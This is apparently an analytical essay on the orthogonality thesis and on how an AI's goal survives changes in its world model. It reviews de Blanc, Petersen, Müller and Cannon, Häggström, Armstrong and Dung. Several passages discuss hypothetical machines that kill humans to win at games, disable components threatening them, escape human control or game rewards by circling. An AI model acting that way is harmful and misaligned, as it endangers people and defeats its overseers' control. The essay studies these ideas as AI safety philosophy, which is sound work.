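Petersen's most important question is whether an object that looks exactly like an ordinary paperclip still counts as one if it will never hold paper, because the machine has turned all the paper and people into paperclips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, he thinks the machine would be considerably less threatening. It would at least need to leave some paper, though it might cover the earth with paper mills to give its paperclips something to hold.

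Designers could answer some, but not all, of these questions in advance. They could also give the machine a sample and tell it to make more things like it, but they would then have to specify what "like" means. Otherwise, the machine might copy the sample's shape, its history or the dust on its surface.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc tried to make the translation systematic. His models have a finite list of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state with some probability, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. To carry the goal across, he uses a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so φ(o|s) is the probability that it assigns new state s to old state o. The new utility is an average of the old ones:

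U_new(s) = Σ φ(o|s) × U_old(o), summed over every old state o

If the map assigns a new state half to an old state worth 1 and half to another worth 0, the new state is worth 0.5.

To choose φ, de Blanc also builds a map from old states back to new ones, and looks for the pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other as well as possible. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there what an action will do, and translating the prediction back should give the same result as predicting directly in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and the translated states should lead the agent to expect the right observations. He picks the maps that minimise the total mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and infinite when the approximation rules out something that can happen.

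He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and then discovers it has five. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. His program started from random guesses and sometimes got stuck on maps that no small change could improve. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and divided the central square about equally between the two old inner squares. The translated goal was to stand at the new right end, as most people would expect.

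The right end is easy to identify in both corridors. Suppose instead that the old corridor has three squares and the agent wants to stand on the middle one. It then discovers that there are four squares. Here are three ways to translate them:

| Translation of "the middle" | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Where the agent should stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither end | left end | middle | middle | right end | Square 2 or 3 |
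| One step from the right end | left end | left end | middle | right end | Square 3 |
| One step from the left end | left end | middle | right end | right end | Square 2 |

In the old corridor, all three phrases described the same square, so nobody had to choose between them.

With the sensors described above, de Blanc's method rejects both "one step" maps. If the agent treats square 2 as the left end, for example, it will be certain of seeing the left end there, and it won't. This mismatch is infinite, whereas the "neither end" map gets every observation right. But the choice of map doesn't depend on the utility function or on why the designers wanted the agent in the middle. If they wanted it to guard a door one step from the right end, the "neither end" map is the wrong translation.

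Suppose the agent is blind and can use only its movements to choose a map. If we pair each map with the best map back, the total mismatch is about 9.5 bits for "neither end" and 7.2 bits for each "one step" map. "Neither end" does worse because a step right from the old middle always reached the right end, while a step right from square 2 reaches only square 3. The two "one step" maps tie because they are mirror images, yet they send the agent to different squares. Even if the agent knew everything about how the corridor works, it could still have no reason to prefer one of them.

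De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models of this kind and takes too much computation for large ones.

### The claim that fixed goals are impossible

Some writers think the problem rules out fixed final goals. Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, argues that an AI capable of pioneering science would have to be open to changes in its values. This argument would exclude a machine that fills the universe with paperclips, but many other dangerous machines would still be possible. Totschnig claims only that a general AI "may very well" modify its final goal as its understanding develops.

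*The Collapse of Fixed Goals* (2025), a self-published essay, goes further and calls the paperclip maximiser "cognitively impossible". It argues that the word "paperclip" means nothing to an agent until the agent interprets it through a model of the world, so the meaning changes when the model does. On this view, any agent that understands why people asked for paperclips will also understand when the request no longer applies, and harmful goals should therefore disappear as the agent reinterprets them.

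*Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025), a companion post, illustrates the change in meaning with the goal of curing cancer. It says people in 1950 thought of cancer as one disease, but researchers have since found hundreds of ways cells go wrong, so the meaning of "cure" has had to change too. This is true, but a doctor from 1950 would still consider a patient cured if their tumours had gone for good.

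*Conditionalism and Goal Interpretation* (McFadzean, 2025, with ChatGPT 5.2 listed as co-author) states this formally. In it, a goal is a finite string of symbols, G. To evaluate anything, the agent needs an interpretation I(G, M_w, M_s), which also depends on its model of the world, M_w, and its model of itself, M_s. Two models can make identical predictions but divide the world up differently, so an agent's predictions could stabilise while its interpretation of the goal kept changing. In the example of the blind agent in the corridor, better predictions can fail to settle what the goal means.

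McFadzean's theorem concludes only that intelligence, learning and reflection do not guarantee a fixed final goal, which is much weaker than the claim that a fixed goal is impossible. A goal could still stay fixed without a guarantee. McFadzean also accepts that a goal could be stable if the agent had some further structure, such as a preferred ontology or an "external referential anchor" that ties the goal's words to things in the world. Someone who thinks paperclip maximisers are possible can reply that they would have this kind of structure.

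*The Collapse of Fixed Goals* also undermines its own conclusion. It argues that a machine couldn't redefine "paperclip" as whatever is easiest to make, because interpretation must track the truth and an agent that deceived itself would become worse at predicting the world. But the same constraint would keep the machine making paperclips. When it learns quantum physics, it will learn what the paperclips on the desk are made of, not that there are none.

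The argument about why people asked for paperclips assumes that the machine's final goal is to carry out a request. A machine whose goal was to do what its makers meant would have good reason to stop once they had enough paperclips, but one whose goal was to make paperclips could understand its makers equally well and carry on. In the version of the story Yudkowsky had in mind, nobody asked for paperclips, so there would be no request to interpret.

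### Goals that refer to things

A goal may refer to things in the world without depending on the agent's current description of them. In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that many ordinary words work like this. People used "water" for the stuff in rivers long before they knew chemistry, and when chemists discovered that it was H₂O, they learned more about the same stuff. A paperclip maximiser could similarly aim to make more of whatever existing paperclips are, and treat each new theory of the world as information about them.

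McFadzean replies to such proposals that the agent still represents physical things through a model, which changes as it learns. The agent's beliefs about its target do change this way, but the target itself need not, just as a sailor can revise her estimate of the distance to a harbour without changing her destination.

This is harder to build into a machine. *Ontology identification*, an article on LessWrong, considers a machine that tries to make as much diamond as possible. If the designers define diamond by how it looks through the machine's camera, the machine can put pictures of diamonds in front of the camera. They could instead define it as whatever causes pictures of diamonds, but the machine would then need a model in which it could identify causes, and several things might qualify, such as a jeweller's window or a printing press.

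Even if the goal's terms still refer to something in the machine's new picture of the world, some cases remain unclear. Suppose the machine's designers know about atoms but not their nuclei, and they define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. When the machine discovers nuclei, it can sensibly decide that carbon atoms are those with six protons. But some of these are carbon-14 atoms, which form the same bonds as ordinary carbon but have two more neutrons and weigh more. The original goal doesn't determine whether they count. The article compares this with people's uncertainty about how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities we value in persons.

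### Where translations agree

Reasonable translations may still match in nearly all ordinary cases. In the corridor, the ends are worthless under all three maps. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that some concepts are certain to translate. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, but use different hidden variables to explain what the sets have in common.

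Their standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled into equilibrium. Either of two well-separated parts of the gas is enough on its own to determine the temperature, and once you know the temperature, you can learn nothing more about one part from the details of the other. Any model that fully explains what the two parts have in common must therefore contain the temperature in some form. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions, only variables that meet both conditions are guaranteed to appear in every such model.

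So de Blanc's temperature agent may have a smaller problem than he suggested, as long as its old and new models agree about the relevant measurements. McFadzean points out that models with the same predictions can differ internally, but the theorem shows that they cannot differ about everything. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that many concepts converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and separately trained neural networks develop similar internal representations.

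But nobody has shown that "paperclip" meets the conditions, and agreement about ordinary cases helps less when the goal pushes an agent towards unusual ones. Dennis notes that in some branches of AI a goal is a state that the agent either reaches or doesn't, such as having enough paperclips. An agent with this kind of goal can fill a cupboard with ordinary paperclips and satisfy every plausible reading of "paperclip". A maximiser will look for whatever yields the highest count, which may well be something its designers never considered, such as the 20-nanometre clip.

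The usual examples may also make agreement look easier than it is. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticises writers for typically choosing crises where it seems fairly obvious how people would want to resolve them.

### Settling the ambiguity and carrying on

If two translations are equally good, an agent can pick one arbitrarily and act on it. The blind agent could walk left until it was sure it had reached the wall, take one step right and stay there. The old goal gives it no reason to prefer the other square, and once it has chosen, it has the usual reason to protect its choice.

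An agent can also keep its old picture of the world when it gains a new one. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* suggests that people keep their everyday model of selves, other people and objects, and consult physics when they need it. *Ontology identification* predicts that a realistic machine would also work at several levels, thinking about wings when it designs an aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. The coin-collecting robot crashed because the prankster replaced the coins in its model with particle physics. If he had kept the coins and added particle physics underneath, the robot could have gone on collecting them.

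Averaging over the possible translations is riskier than picking one. Suppose the maximiser thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that 20-nanometre clips count. If made into tiny clips, the steel in one ordinary paperclip would then yield more than 3 trillion expected paperclips, so the least likely reading of the goal would determine what the maximiser did. *Ontology identification* recommends that the maximiser ask its programmers instead, although it would have to recognise them in its new model.

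An agent could also refuse to reinterpret its goal. In another version of the diamond example, the machine can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees evidence of quantum physics, it concludes that a giant computer made of such atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what it sees. It then tries to make more diamond in the universe outside the simulation. The article points out that a machine would behave identically if it could believe in quantum physics but cared only about diamond made of fundamental carbon atoms, because it would act on the tiny chance that such atoms existed. Its goal would never change, though its behaviour might look strange.

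Dennis finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that holds so rigidly to one idea of a paperclip, but she doubts that this shows one is impossible. The diamond machine supports her doubt, at least in theory, though nobody could build it because it needs unlimited computing power.

### Petersen's step from coherence to ethics

Petersen accepts that a superintelligence might reinterpret its goal without giving it up, but argues that this process could make the machine ethical. A machine cannot start with a complete definition of a complex goal, so it has to learn what its goal is. He thinks it would look for the interpretation that best fits its other aims and its beliefs about the world, much as Richardson thinks people revise their ends.

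This coherence has to extend over time. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, who imagines a woman called Hortense who doesn't care about pain she will feel on a future Tuesday, though when Tuesday comes she cares about it as much as anyone would. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when the day arrives, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that a coherent planner must be able to count on its later selves to cooperate.

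A machine can copy itself, merge with others or build a successor, so it may be unclear which later programs are the same self. Bostrom suggested that we might keep track of such agents by the goals they share, which he called "teleological threads". Petersen adds that these threads also extend back to the machine's designers, who aimed it at their goals just as it aims its successors at its own. To learn what its goal is, the machine should therefore consider why its designers wanted paperclips, and it will conclude that they wanted useful ones.

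The designers might have been malicious, but other people helped shape their goals, and Petersen thinks the machine would find no sharp line between one person's goals and another's. It would have to look for a coherent way to combine the goals of all creatures, which he thinks "plausibly just is ethical reasoning".

This argument is weakest where it extends cooperation from the agent's successors back to its designers. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to cooperate with its successors because they will make paperclips. Its designers' purposes give it no similar reason, unless its goal already refers to them. Those purposes may be good evidence of what somebody meant by "paperclip", but the maximiser can learn what they were without adopting them.

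We don't treat our own origins the way Petersen expects the machine to treat its designers. If coherence required us to adopt the goals of whatever shaped us, we would have to regard contraception as a mistake, since it hinders the spread of our genes.

The lack of sharp lines also doesn't give everyone's goals equal weight. We can tell noon from midnight even though there is no exact moment at which evening becomes night. Similarly, a machine could accept that its thread shades gradually into other people's and still give distant goals very little weight. Coherence doesn't determine which goals the machine has to include either. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering, and concedes that whether coherence alone makes an agent ethical is highly controversial.

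He allows an exception for simple goals that a machine wouldn't have to learn. He says "we would still be in serious trouble" if designers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and range of sizes, and this goal were enough to get a superintelligence started. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. His conclusion lists five claims that he thinks Bostrom should accept, and he adds the claim about designers as a sixth. If the six were independent and each were 82% likely to be true, the chance that all were true would be about 30%. The claim about designers seems much less than 82% likely.

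### How fixed a goal has to be

Whether an optimiser's goal stays fixed when it is reinterpreted is a matter of degree, because there is no precise point at which a new reading becomes a new goal. We can still compare two readings by how similarly they rank outcomes. A machine that decides carbon-14 counts as carbon will rank almost every outcome as it did before. But if a machine decides that "paperclip" means anything that brings order to an office, it will rank many outcomes differently, and saying that it had kept its goal would be misleading.

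People who think a superintelligence must be able to revise its goals should therefore not count every reinterpretation of a goal as a revision. Otherwise, the paperclip maximiser would meet their requirement by deciding whether staples count as paperclips.

Reinterpreting a goal also need not bring it closer to anything people value. The maximiser might decide that paperclips must be useful and leave some of us alive to use them, or it might decide that 20-nanometre clips count and use all the steel to make them. Whether any moral truths would guide its choice is a separate question. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* argues that, of the goals we can now program, only those stated purely in physical quantities, such as the computing capacity of the universe, are sure to stay well defined as a machine learns more. It finds no reason to think that any of these goals would favour human survival,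 and suggests that a superintelligence pursuing one could do better by eliminating us.

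## Whether superior intelligence must include judging ends

A machine might understand moral arguments better than any philosopher and still make paperclips. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear such a machine use "intelligence" in two senses. Instrumental intelligence is skill at reaching given goals. General intelligence is the kind people have, which also lets them reflect on their goals and sometimes change them.

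### An argument with two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the usual argument for existential risk (the risk of human extinction) from two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and that humans could not control it. The second is the orthogonality thesis. If both are true, a machine that nobody can control might have a goal that conflicts with our survival.

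They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Writers usually explain superintelligence as human intelligence, only much greater. When Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, however, he takes intelligence to be roughly a capacity for instrumental reasoning. Müller and Cannon mark the difference with indices, g for general and i for instrumental:

1. Superintelligent(g) AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
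2. Any level of intelligence(i) can go with any goal.
3. Therefore, superintelligent(g,i) AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument uses one word in two senses. By the same reasoning, we could argue that crows have no dark feathers, because feathers are light and nothing light is dark.

Müller and Cannon point out that if instrumental intelligence is one part of general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis holds only for that part. Similarly, any level of skill at arithmetic can go with any degree of honesty, but if a good accountant has to be both numerate and honest, it doesn't follow that a good accountant can be dishonest.

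### General intelligence in both premises

Müller and Cannon first try to repair the argument by reading both premises as claims about general intelligence. They think this reading makes the orthogonality thesis hard to believe, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. Even someone who had grown up wanting only to count grains of sand could reconsider and decide to live differently. Müller and Cannon expect an intellect far greater than ours to be able to do the same.

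A defender of the thesis would have to make one of four claims about intelligent agents:

1. They cannot reflect on their goals.
2. They can, but they don't.
3. They reflect on their goals but never revise them.
4. They revise their goals but don't act on the new ones.

Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes reflect, revise and act accordingly.

This shows that a general intelligence can revise its goals, but not that every general intelligence must. People also get bored and fall in love, and we don't conclude that every machine with greater cognitive abilities would too. The sand counter presumably also wants friends and comfort, so unlike a machine with only one final goal, he has something to weigh against counting sand.

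### Instrumental intelligence in both premises

The second repair makes both premises about instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon grant that a machine could have a superhuman amount of it but doubt that this would be enough to threaten humanity. AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero are already superhuman at board games and endanger nobody, and a chess program has no information about the world beyond the board.

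Omohundro imagined a chess computer that works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. Müller and Cannon suggest that it might also study its opponents' psychology, or decide that killing everyone was the safest way to win. But to have these thoughts, it must step outside the game and consider what else is relevant. They call this moving between frames and regard it as an important feature of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child does this when he sees that the point is for both to enjoy the game and lets the child win.

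Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to follow his orders and stay alive, and his problem hardly changes during the battle. The general must keep redefining her problem as the situation changes, and she may decide to lose one battle in order to win the war. Müller and Cannon think a machine would need the general's kind of intelligence to endanger humanity. They ask why a machine that could work out what was relevant to its goal would fail to recognise that reflecting on the goal was relevant too. Any line between these two abilities seems arbitrary to them.

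But the general in this example never questions a final goal. She gives up a battle because she wants to win the war, and a paperclip maximiser could give up a factory for the same kind of reason. A general who resigned because she had come to think the war unjust would be a better example of judging ends. The adult at the chessboard comes closer, since he gives up winning for something that matters more to him, but he already cared about the child.

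There is also a natural line between judging what is relevant to a goal and judging the goal itself. A planner can test whether electricity is relevant by predicting how a power cut would affect its chances of winning. If winning is its only final goal, it has no similar test for whether winning is worth pursuing. It could check whether wanting to win leads to more wins, but this would nearly always favour the goal it already has.

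### What an improved Go program could think

Müller and Cannon illustrate their objection with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and vastly improved version of AlphaGo. They list 14 thoughts and say that, on the view they are criticising, the program could have the first four but not the other ten. Six of these thoughts appear below in slightly different words, with what the program would need in order to accept each one:

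| Thought | Available to the program, on the view they criticise? | What it needs in order to accept the thought |
|---|---|---|
| I can't win if someone turns me off | Yes | A prediction about winning |
| I should kill all humans, because I would be more likely to win | Yes | A prediction about winning |
| World domination may cause suffering and violate rights | No | Knowledge of people and of what they call rights |
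| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | No | Possibly only a prediction about winning |
| Stabbing someone hurts them, so I should avoid it | No | A fact about pain and a reason to care about it |
| Some goals are better than others | No | A standard for comparing goals |

Some of the thoughts that a fixed-goal optimiser supposedly cannot have are about ordinary facts. A program that understood people well enough to bribe them would know that dominating them makes them suffer. It might also want consistent goals if inconsistency made it lose games.

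The word "should" also has two senses in the list. When the program thinks it should kill all humans, "should" means that doing so would help it win. When it thinks it should avoid stabbing someone because that would hurt, "should" has its moral sense. A machine could therefore accept the first thought and reject the second without drawing an arbitrary line between them.

### Considering a thought and accepting it

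Häggström agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals. He rejects the first of the four claims because it contradicts the definition of superintelligence. He also rejects the fourth, because an AI's goal is by definition whatever it acts to achieve, so it must act on any goal it has.

He leaves the second claim open. He thinks a superintelligent machine would often reflect on its instrumental goals, but he is unsure how often it would reflect on its final one. People seem to step back and consider their lives more than other animals do and, "extrapolating wildly" from this, a superintelligence might do so even more. He thinks the answer may depend on the machine's design.

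This leaves the third claim, which he largely accepts, because a paperclip maximiser would judge any new goal by its present one.

Häggström then distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be "accessible" to a machine. A thought is weakly accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also come to believe it. Everything people can consider is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, including every thought on Müller and Cannon's list.

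Strong accessibility is different because greater intelligence can make a thought less accessible. Häggström's example is the belief that the moon is made of green cheese, which a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept because it is false. If AlphaGo+++ doesn't come to believe that killing all humans has negative utility, its intelligence may likewise be the reason. Häggström says that to an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins, it has exactly zero utility, and the belief is false.

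His general point is sound, but his example depends on what "negative utility" means. A program that interpreted English well would not take most people's "bad" to mean "loses games of Go". The thought may be true in their sense of the words even if it is false in the program's.

Häggström also considers taking "negative utility" to mean more violations of the Ten Commandments, or a lower total of pleasure minus suffering in the world. The program could then agree that killing everyone had negative utility and reply that it cared only about Go. The two sides would then agree about what the program can think, but disagree about whether believing that something is wrong would stop it.

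### Müller's answers to his readers

Müller, posting as VCM, answered some of these objections in a LessWrong discussion of the paper. He stressed that he and Cannon were not denying existential risk from AI. They had looked for a sound argument for it and had tried but failed to strengthen the best one they found.

One reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI think only that it could escape human control, not that it definitely would. Müller agreed that he and Cannon had meant "definitely", and that the argument might not require it.

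Müller replied to the suggestion that an instrumental superintelligence would be dangerous enough by saying that such intelligence would be "very limited". He thought that a machine would need to be fairly general to threaten humanity, and that this much generality would exclude orthogonality. This last claim is the main one his critics reject, and the examples in the paper don't establish it. The general's ability to change her plans is different from the ability to change what she ultimately wants, and Müller would need to show that a machine can't have much of the first without the second.

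He also said that he and Cannon were perhaps assuming that the results of reflecting on goals are "not random". But reflection can be orderly and still lead different people to different conclusions. Two generals on opposite sides of a war might each spend twenty years thinking about their loyalties, remove inconsistencies from their beliefs, and end up more devoted to their own countries. Neither result would be random, and the two would still be enemies.

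Müller accepted that he and Cannon had no theory of how goals relate to one another. He said an agent might have to keep some goal fixed in order to judge anything, but that deciding this would take a theory of normative judgement, which they didn't have. This is a large gap in their argument, because Häggström's case depends on what a machine would use to compare one final goal with another.

### Armstrong's defence of orthogonality

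In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis at greater length than Bostrom did, and sets aside the question of whether there are moral truths. He says philosophers can't currently settle that question by experiment, while his own question, about which goals people could program into a machine, is mainly empirical.

Armstrong thinks "intelligence" has too many connotations and prefers "efficiency". His restricted thesis is that highly efficient agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is simple enough to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues for it mostly by describing what someone who denies it must believe. If no highly efficient agent in the real world could have a certain goal, G, then a being with unlimited intelligence and resources that wanted G would fail if it tried to design such an agent.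 A well-funded human society would also fail, even after a million years of work, and no kind of training or evolution could ever produce one.

He counts a society as an agent, so he adds that a rich society determined to achieve G would also be unable to do so. This seems wrong for a goal like making paperclips, since people have devoted themselves to stranger projects.

But people also do many things for other reasons. They may make paperclips for a salary, or because somebody is pointing a gun at them. Armstrong suggests a program that works by a similar threat. One part measures progress towards G and threatens to erase the other part, a human-level AI that wants above all to keep running. The whole program then pursues G, though it might not do so for long, because a clever AI would look for a way to disable the part threatening it. Armstrong thinks the AI might also adopt G, as hostages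 sometimes come to share their captors' aims.

Anyone who thinks that all superintelligent machines would converge on a few goals also has to explain why their designers could never prevent it. Immoral designers, for example, would take precautions to keep their machine immoral. Armstrong quotes an online commenter who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

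One of Armstrong's arguments concerns "oracles", superintelligent machines that accurately answer questions about the world. If engineers could build an oracle, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI would query the oracle about the outcome of each possible action and choose the action that best served G. Together the two machines would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. Armstrong concludes that if the orthogonality thesis is false, nobody can build an oracle.

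Müller and Cannon could reply that answering any question about the world takes general intelligence, and that a generally intelligent oracle might object to G and refuse to help. But this reply assumes that every sufficiently good predictor would care how people used its predictions. Armstrong's argument at least shows how much they would have to prove. He claims only to have made the thesis much more likely for machines that people could build, not to have proved it.

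### Whether moral reasoning comes with the rest

We might expect a superintelligence to be good at ethics because it would be good at reasoning in general. Dung considers this objection to the orthogonality thesis in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). People use many of the same abilities to judge moral and scientific arguments, so it would be surprising if a machine surpassed us in everything except ethics.

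In a blog summary of the article, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. This may suggest that their intellect helped them see what was wrong with Nazism, but many of the scientists who fled were Jewish and had no choice. Armstrong lists several scientists who did support the Nazis or commit atrocities, including the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller. In any case, all these scientists were humans with similar brains and upbringings, so their choices are weak evidence about machines.

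The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested, based partly on evidence about psychopaths' cognitive deficits, that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, removing a machine's responsiveness to moral considerations might seriously damage its ability to solve other problems.

Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not skill in moral reasoning. It allows a superintelligence to write the best ethics papers in the world and know exactly what it morally ought to do. If its only final goal is paperclips, this knowledge gives it no motive to act morally, and it normally has no reason to change its goal to match what it knows.

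This answers the claim that intelligence brings moral understanding, but it is less convincing against Railton. Someone who responds to another person's pain usually does more than notice it. If Railton means that an agent must be moved by moral considerations to learn well about the rest of the world, he is proposing a connection between intelligence and goals. Dung himself says that a critic of orthogonality would have to show this kind of connection, where an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities.

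Whether the ability to learn is connected to concern for others is an empirical question, and psychopaths are weak evidence about machines. If the same brain abnormality impairs both in humans, that is a fact about human brains and doesn't show that every possible learner needs concern for others.

Today's AI systems offer more relevant evidence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a 2026 paper, says that language models consistently show a high level of moral understanding and are therefore less likely to exploit badly worded instructions. The paper warns against assuming that a superintelligence would understand morality less well than they do. But moral understanding makes a machine follow the spirit of an instruction only if the machine already aims to do what people mean.

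Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), cite growing evidence that more capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to safety training. Equally capable models don't show the same agreement if they lack that training or if it has been undone. If this is right, intelligence alone doesn't produce the models' apparent values.

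Their own research examined how people judge machines, in nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. In two of the pilot studies, participants rated an AI, then read that a breakthrough had rapidly increased its intelligence. They then judged it more moral but also more dangerous. So people who find it obvious that a superintelligence would be good may be relying on a common habit of thought rather than evidence about machines.

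Dung also draws on how engineers build AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect as much reward as possible, and engineers can choose almost any rule for giving it. Some game-playing systems have learned to move endlessly in circles because this scored points, though it made no sense as a way to play the game. This suggests that a system can become very skilled at pursuing a pointless goal.

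He qualifies this claim. Nobody knows whether a machine could acquire the broad abilities of a superintelligence by training on any reward, or only on certain kinds. It is also unclear what would count as the final goal of a system trained in other ways.

Müller and Cannon's evidence about people still needs an answer, because people seem to revise their final goals. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. But hunger strikers sometimes starve themselves to death for a political cause. They may want food as much as ever, but their behaviour suggests that food and oxygen are not the only things people value for their own sake. Dung's better suggestion is that intelligence and final goals might be independent in machines even if they are not in people, because engineers can set a machine's goals separately from its abilities.

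### Moral truth, moral knowledge and motivation

There may be moral truths that would move any mind that discovered them. Häggström concedes that this would defeat most of his case, though he doubts that it is so. It requires three assumptions, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order when they hold together in the right form:

- Moral realism: some moral claims are objectively true.
- Moral cognitivism, as he uses the term: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn which claims these are.
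- Moral internalism: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them must act on them.

If all three are true, the paperclip maximiser will probably give up its goal. This possibility also makes his answer to Lindenfors partly circular, because most final goals would then be unstable.

Moral realism alone does not show that a superintelligence must judge its ends. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, people and AI have a decent chance of sharing moral values. If a future AI is "a genuine moral agent", it will adopt the true values whether or not its designers want it to. But it is still in question whether a superintelligence would be such an agent. *Against Coercion* also notes that agents can break moral laws, unlike physical laws, and an agent that can break a moral law may do so knowingly.

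Philosophers disagree about the assumptions. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism. In the same group, 41% favoured internalism and 45% favoured externalism, the view that a person can sincerely judge something to be right without any motive to do it. If all the specialists answered both questions, between about 7% and 41% must favour both realism and internalism. If the two views were independent, the figure would be about 27%, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the actual figure is probably lower.

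Müller asked in the LessWrong discussion whether someone can be a moral realist and also accept the orthogonality thesis. A realist who is an externalist can easily accept both. Such a person thinks that turning people into paperclips is objectively wrong, and that a machine could know this and do it anyway.

Dung argues that even a realist who is an internalist can accept the thesis. He considers strong internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something must have some motive to do it. The standard challenge to this view is the amoralist, who might be an excellent professor of ethics but feels no inclination to do what is right. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist but deny that he makes genuine moral judgements, perhaps because he uses "ought" to mean what other people call "ought".

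Internalists can say the same about a machine. If it says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalism implies that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. The view doesn't imply that the machine couldn't exist or that it would be worse at making paperclips. Many internalists hold weaker views, on which moral judgements motivate only people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal, or on which other motives can outweigh the moral one. These views give even less reason to doubt that such a machine is possible.

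So the Tall Order's assumptions about knowledge and motivation are in tension. If moral knowledge includes being motivated by it, we can't assume that intelligence alone is enough to acquire it. If it requires only the ability to give the right answers and explain them, intelligence may be enough, but we need another reason to expect a machine to act on that knowledge.

Bostrom anticipated this argument in a passage quoted by the LessWrong post *the domain of orthogonality*. He allows that moral facts might motivate anyone who fully comprehended them, but suggests that a machine could lack a faculty needed for full comprehension and still have perfect instrumental rationality. This protects the orthogonality thesis, but a machine without that faculty might not surpass people at everything that matters in ethics.

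Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes that an AI would have an ethics of its own only if it had three connected capacities: working out moral principles for itself, intending to do what those principles say is right, and revising them when they conflict. A paperclip maximiser could be very good at working out and revising moral principles, for instance because selling treatises on ethics would help it buy steel. But it would lack the second capacity, because it would never intend to follow the principles for their own sake. Understanding ethics better than people do therefore doesn't imply caring about it, unless we define understanding to include caring.

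Müller and Cannon consider whether moral insight without moral motivation could rescue the standard argument. They object that a defender would have to show that a superintelligent AI without motivation is possible and would be dangerous. But a machine without moral motivation can still have other motives, such as the paperclip maximiser's goal of making paperclips. Müller and Cannon also say that this rescue would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary, whereas Dung thinks it is just what the thesis claims.

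They also consider whether relativism could rescue the position, since reflection can't discover a better goal if every goal is as good as any other. They say that defenders would have to admit that extinction is a "risk" only by their own ethics, and that nobody could discuss whether another ethics was better. Häggström calls this a straw man, because he is very sceptical of moral realism and still debates ethical positions almost every day.

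Even if the Tall Order is true, it might not save us. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of what would happen if the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and suffering matter. A superintelligence that acted on it would have strong reasons to convert all available matter into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so we would all die. Bostrom suggests a compromise for the case where we can still choose the machine's values, in which it would convert nearly everything else but leave us the Milky Way.

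### How many places reflection could lead

Häggström pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through a space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the path could settle at most of the points in this space. If the Tall Order is true, it could settle only at the goal that the true morality prescribes, or at one of a few such goals if that morality leaves some choices open. The picture also allows for positions between these extremes, in which the path could settle at any of a moderate number of points.

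The two generals illustrate the moderate case. People might give up many loyalties after careful thought but keep a few, such as devotion to one country or another. Reflection would then rule out many goals without leading everyone to the same one. Häggström says that engineers would have to find out which end points of reflection were good and give a machine an initial goal that led to one of them. Müller's assumption that reflection is not random is compatible with all of this.

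### Who may use the word

Some writers try to settle the matter by definition. Morari's definition of intelligence includes integrating knowledge into action, so an agent that knows what is right and doesn't do it is not fully intelligent. His example is a smoker who knows that smoking kills. But the smoker presumably wants to live, so he is failing by his own standards, whereas a paperclip maximiser that ignores what it knows about ethics is not, since it uses everything it knows to make paperclips.

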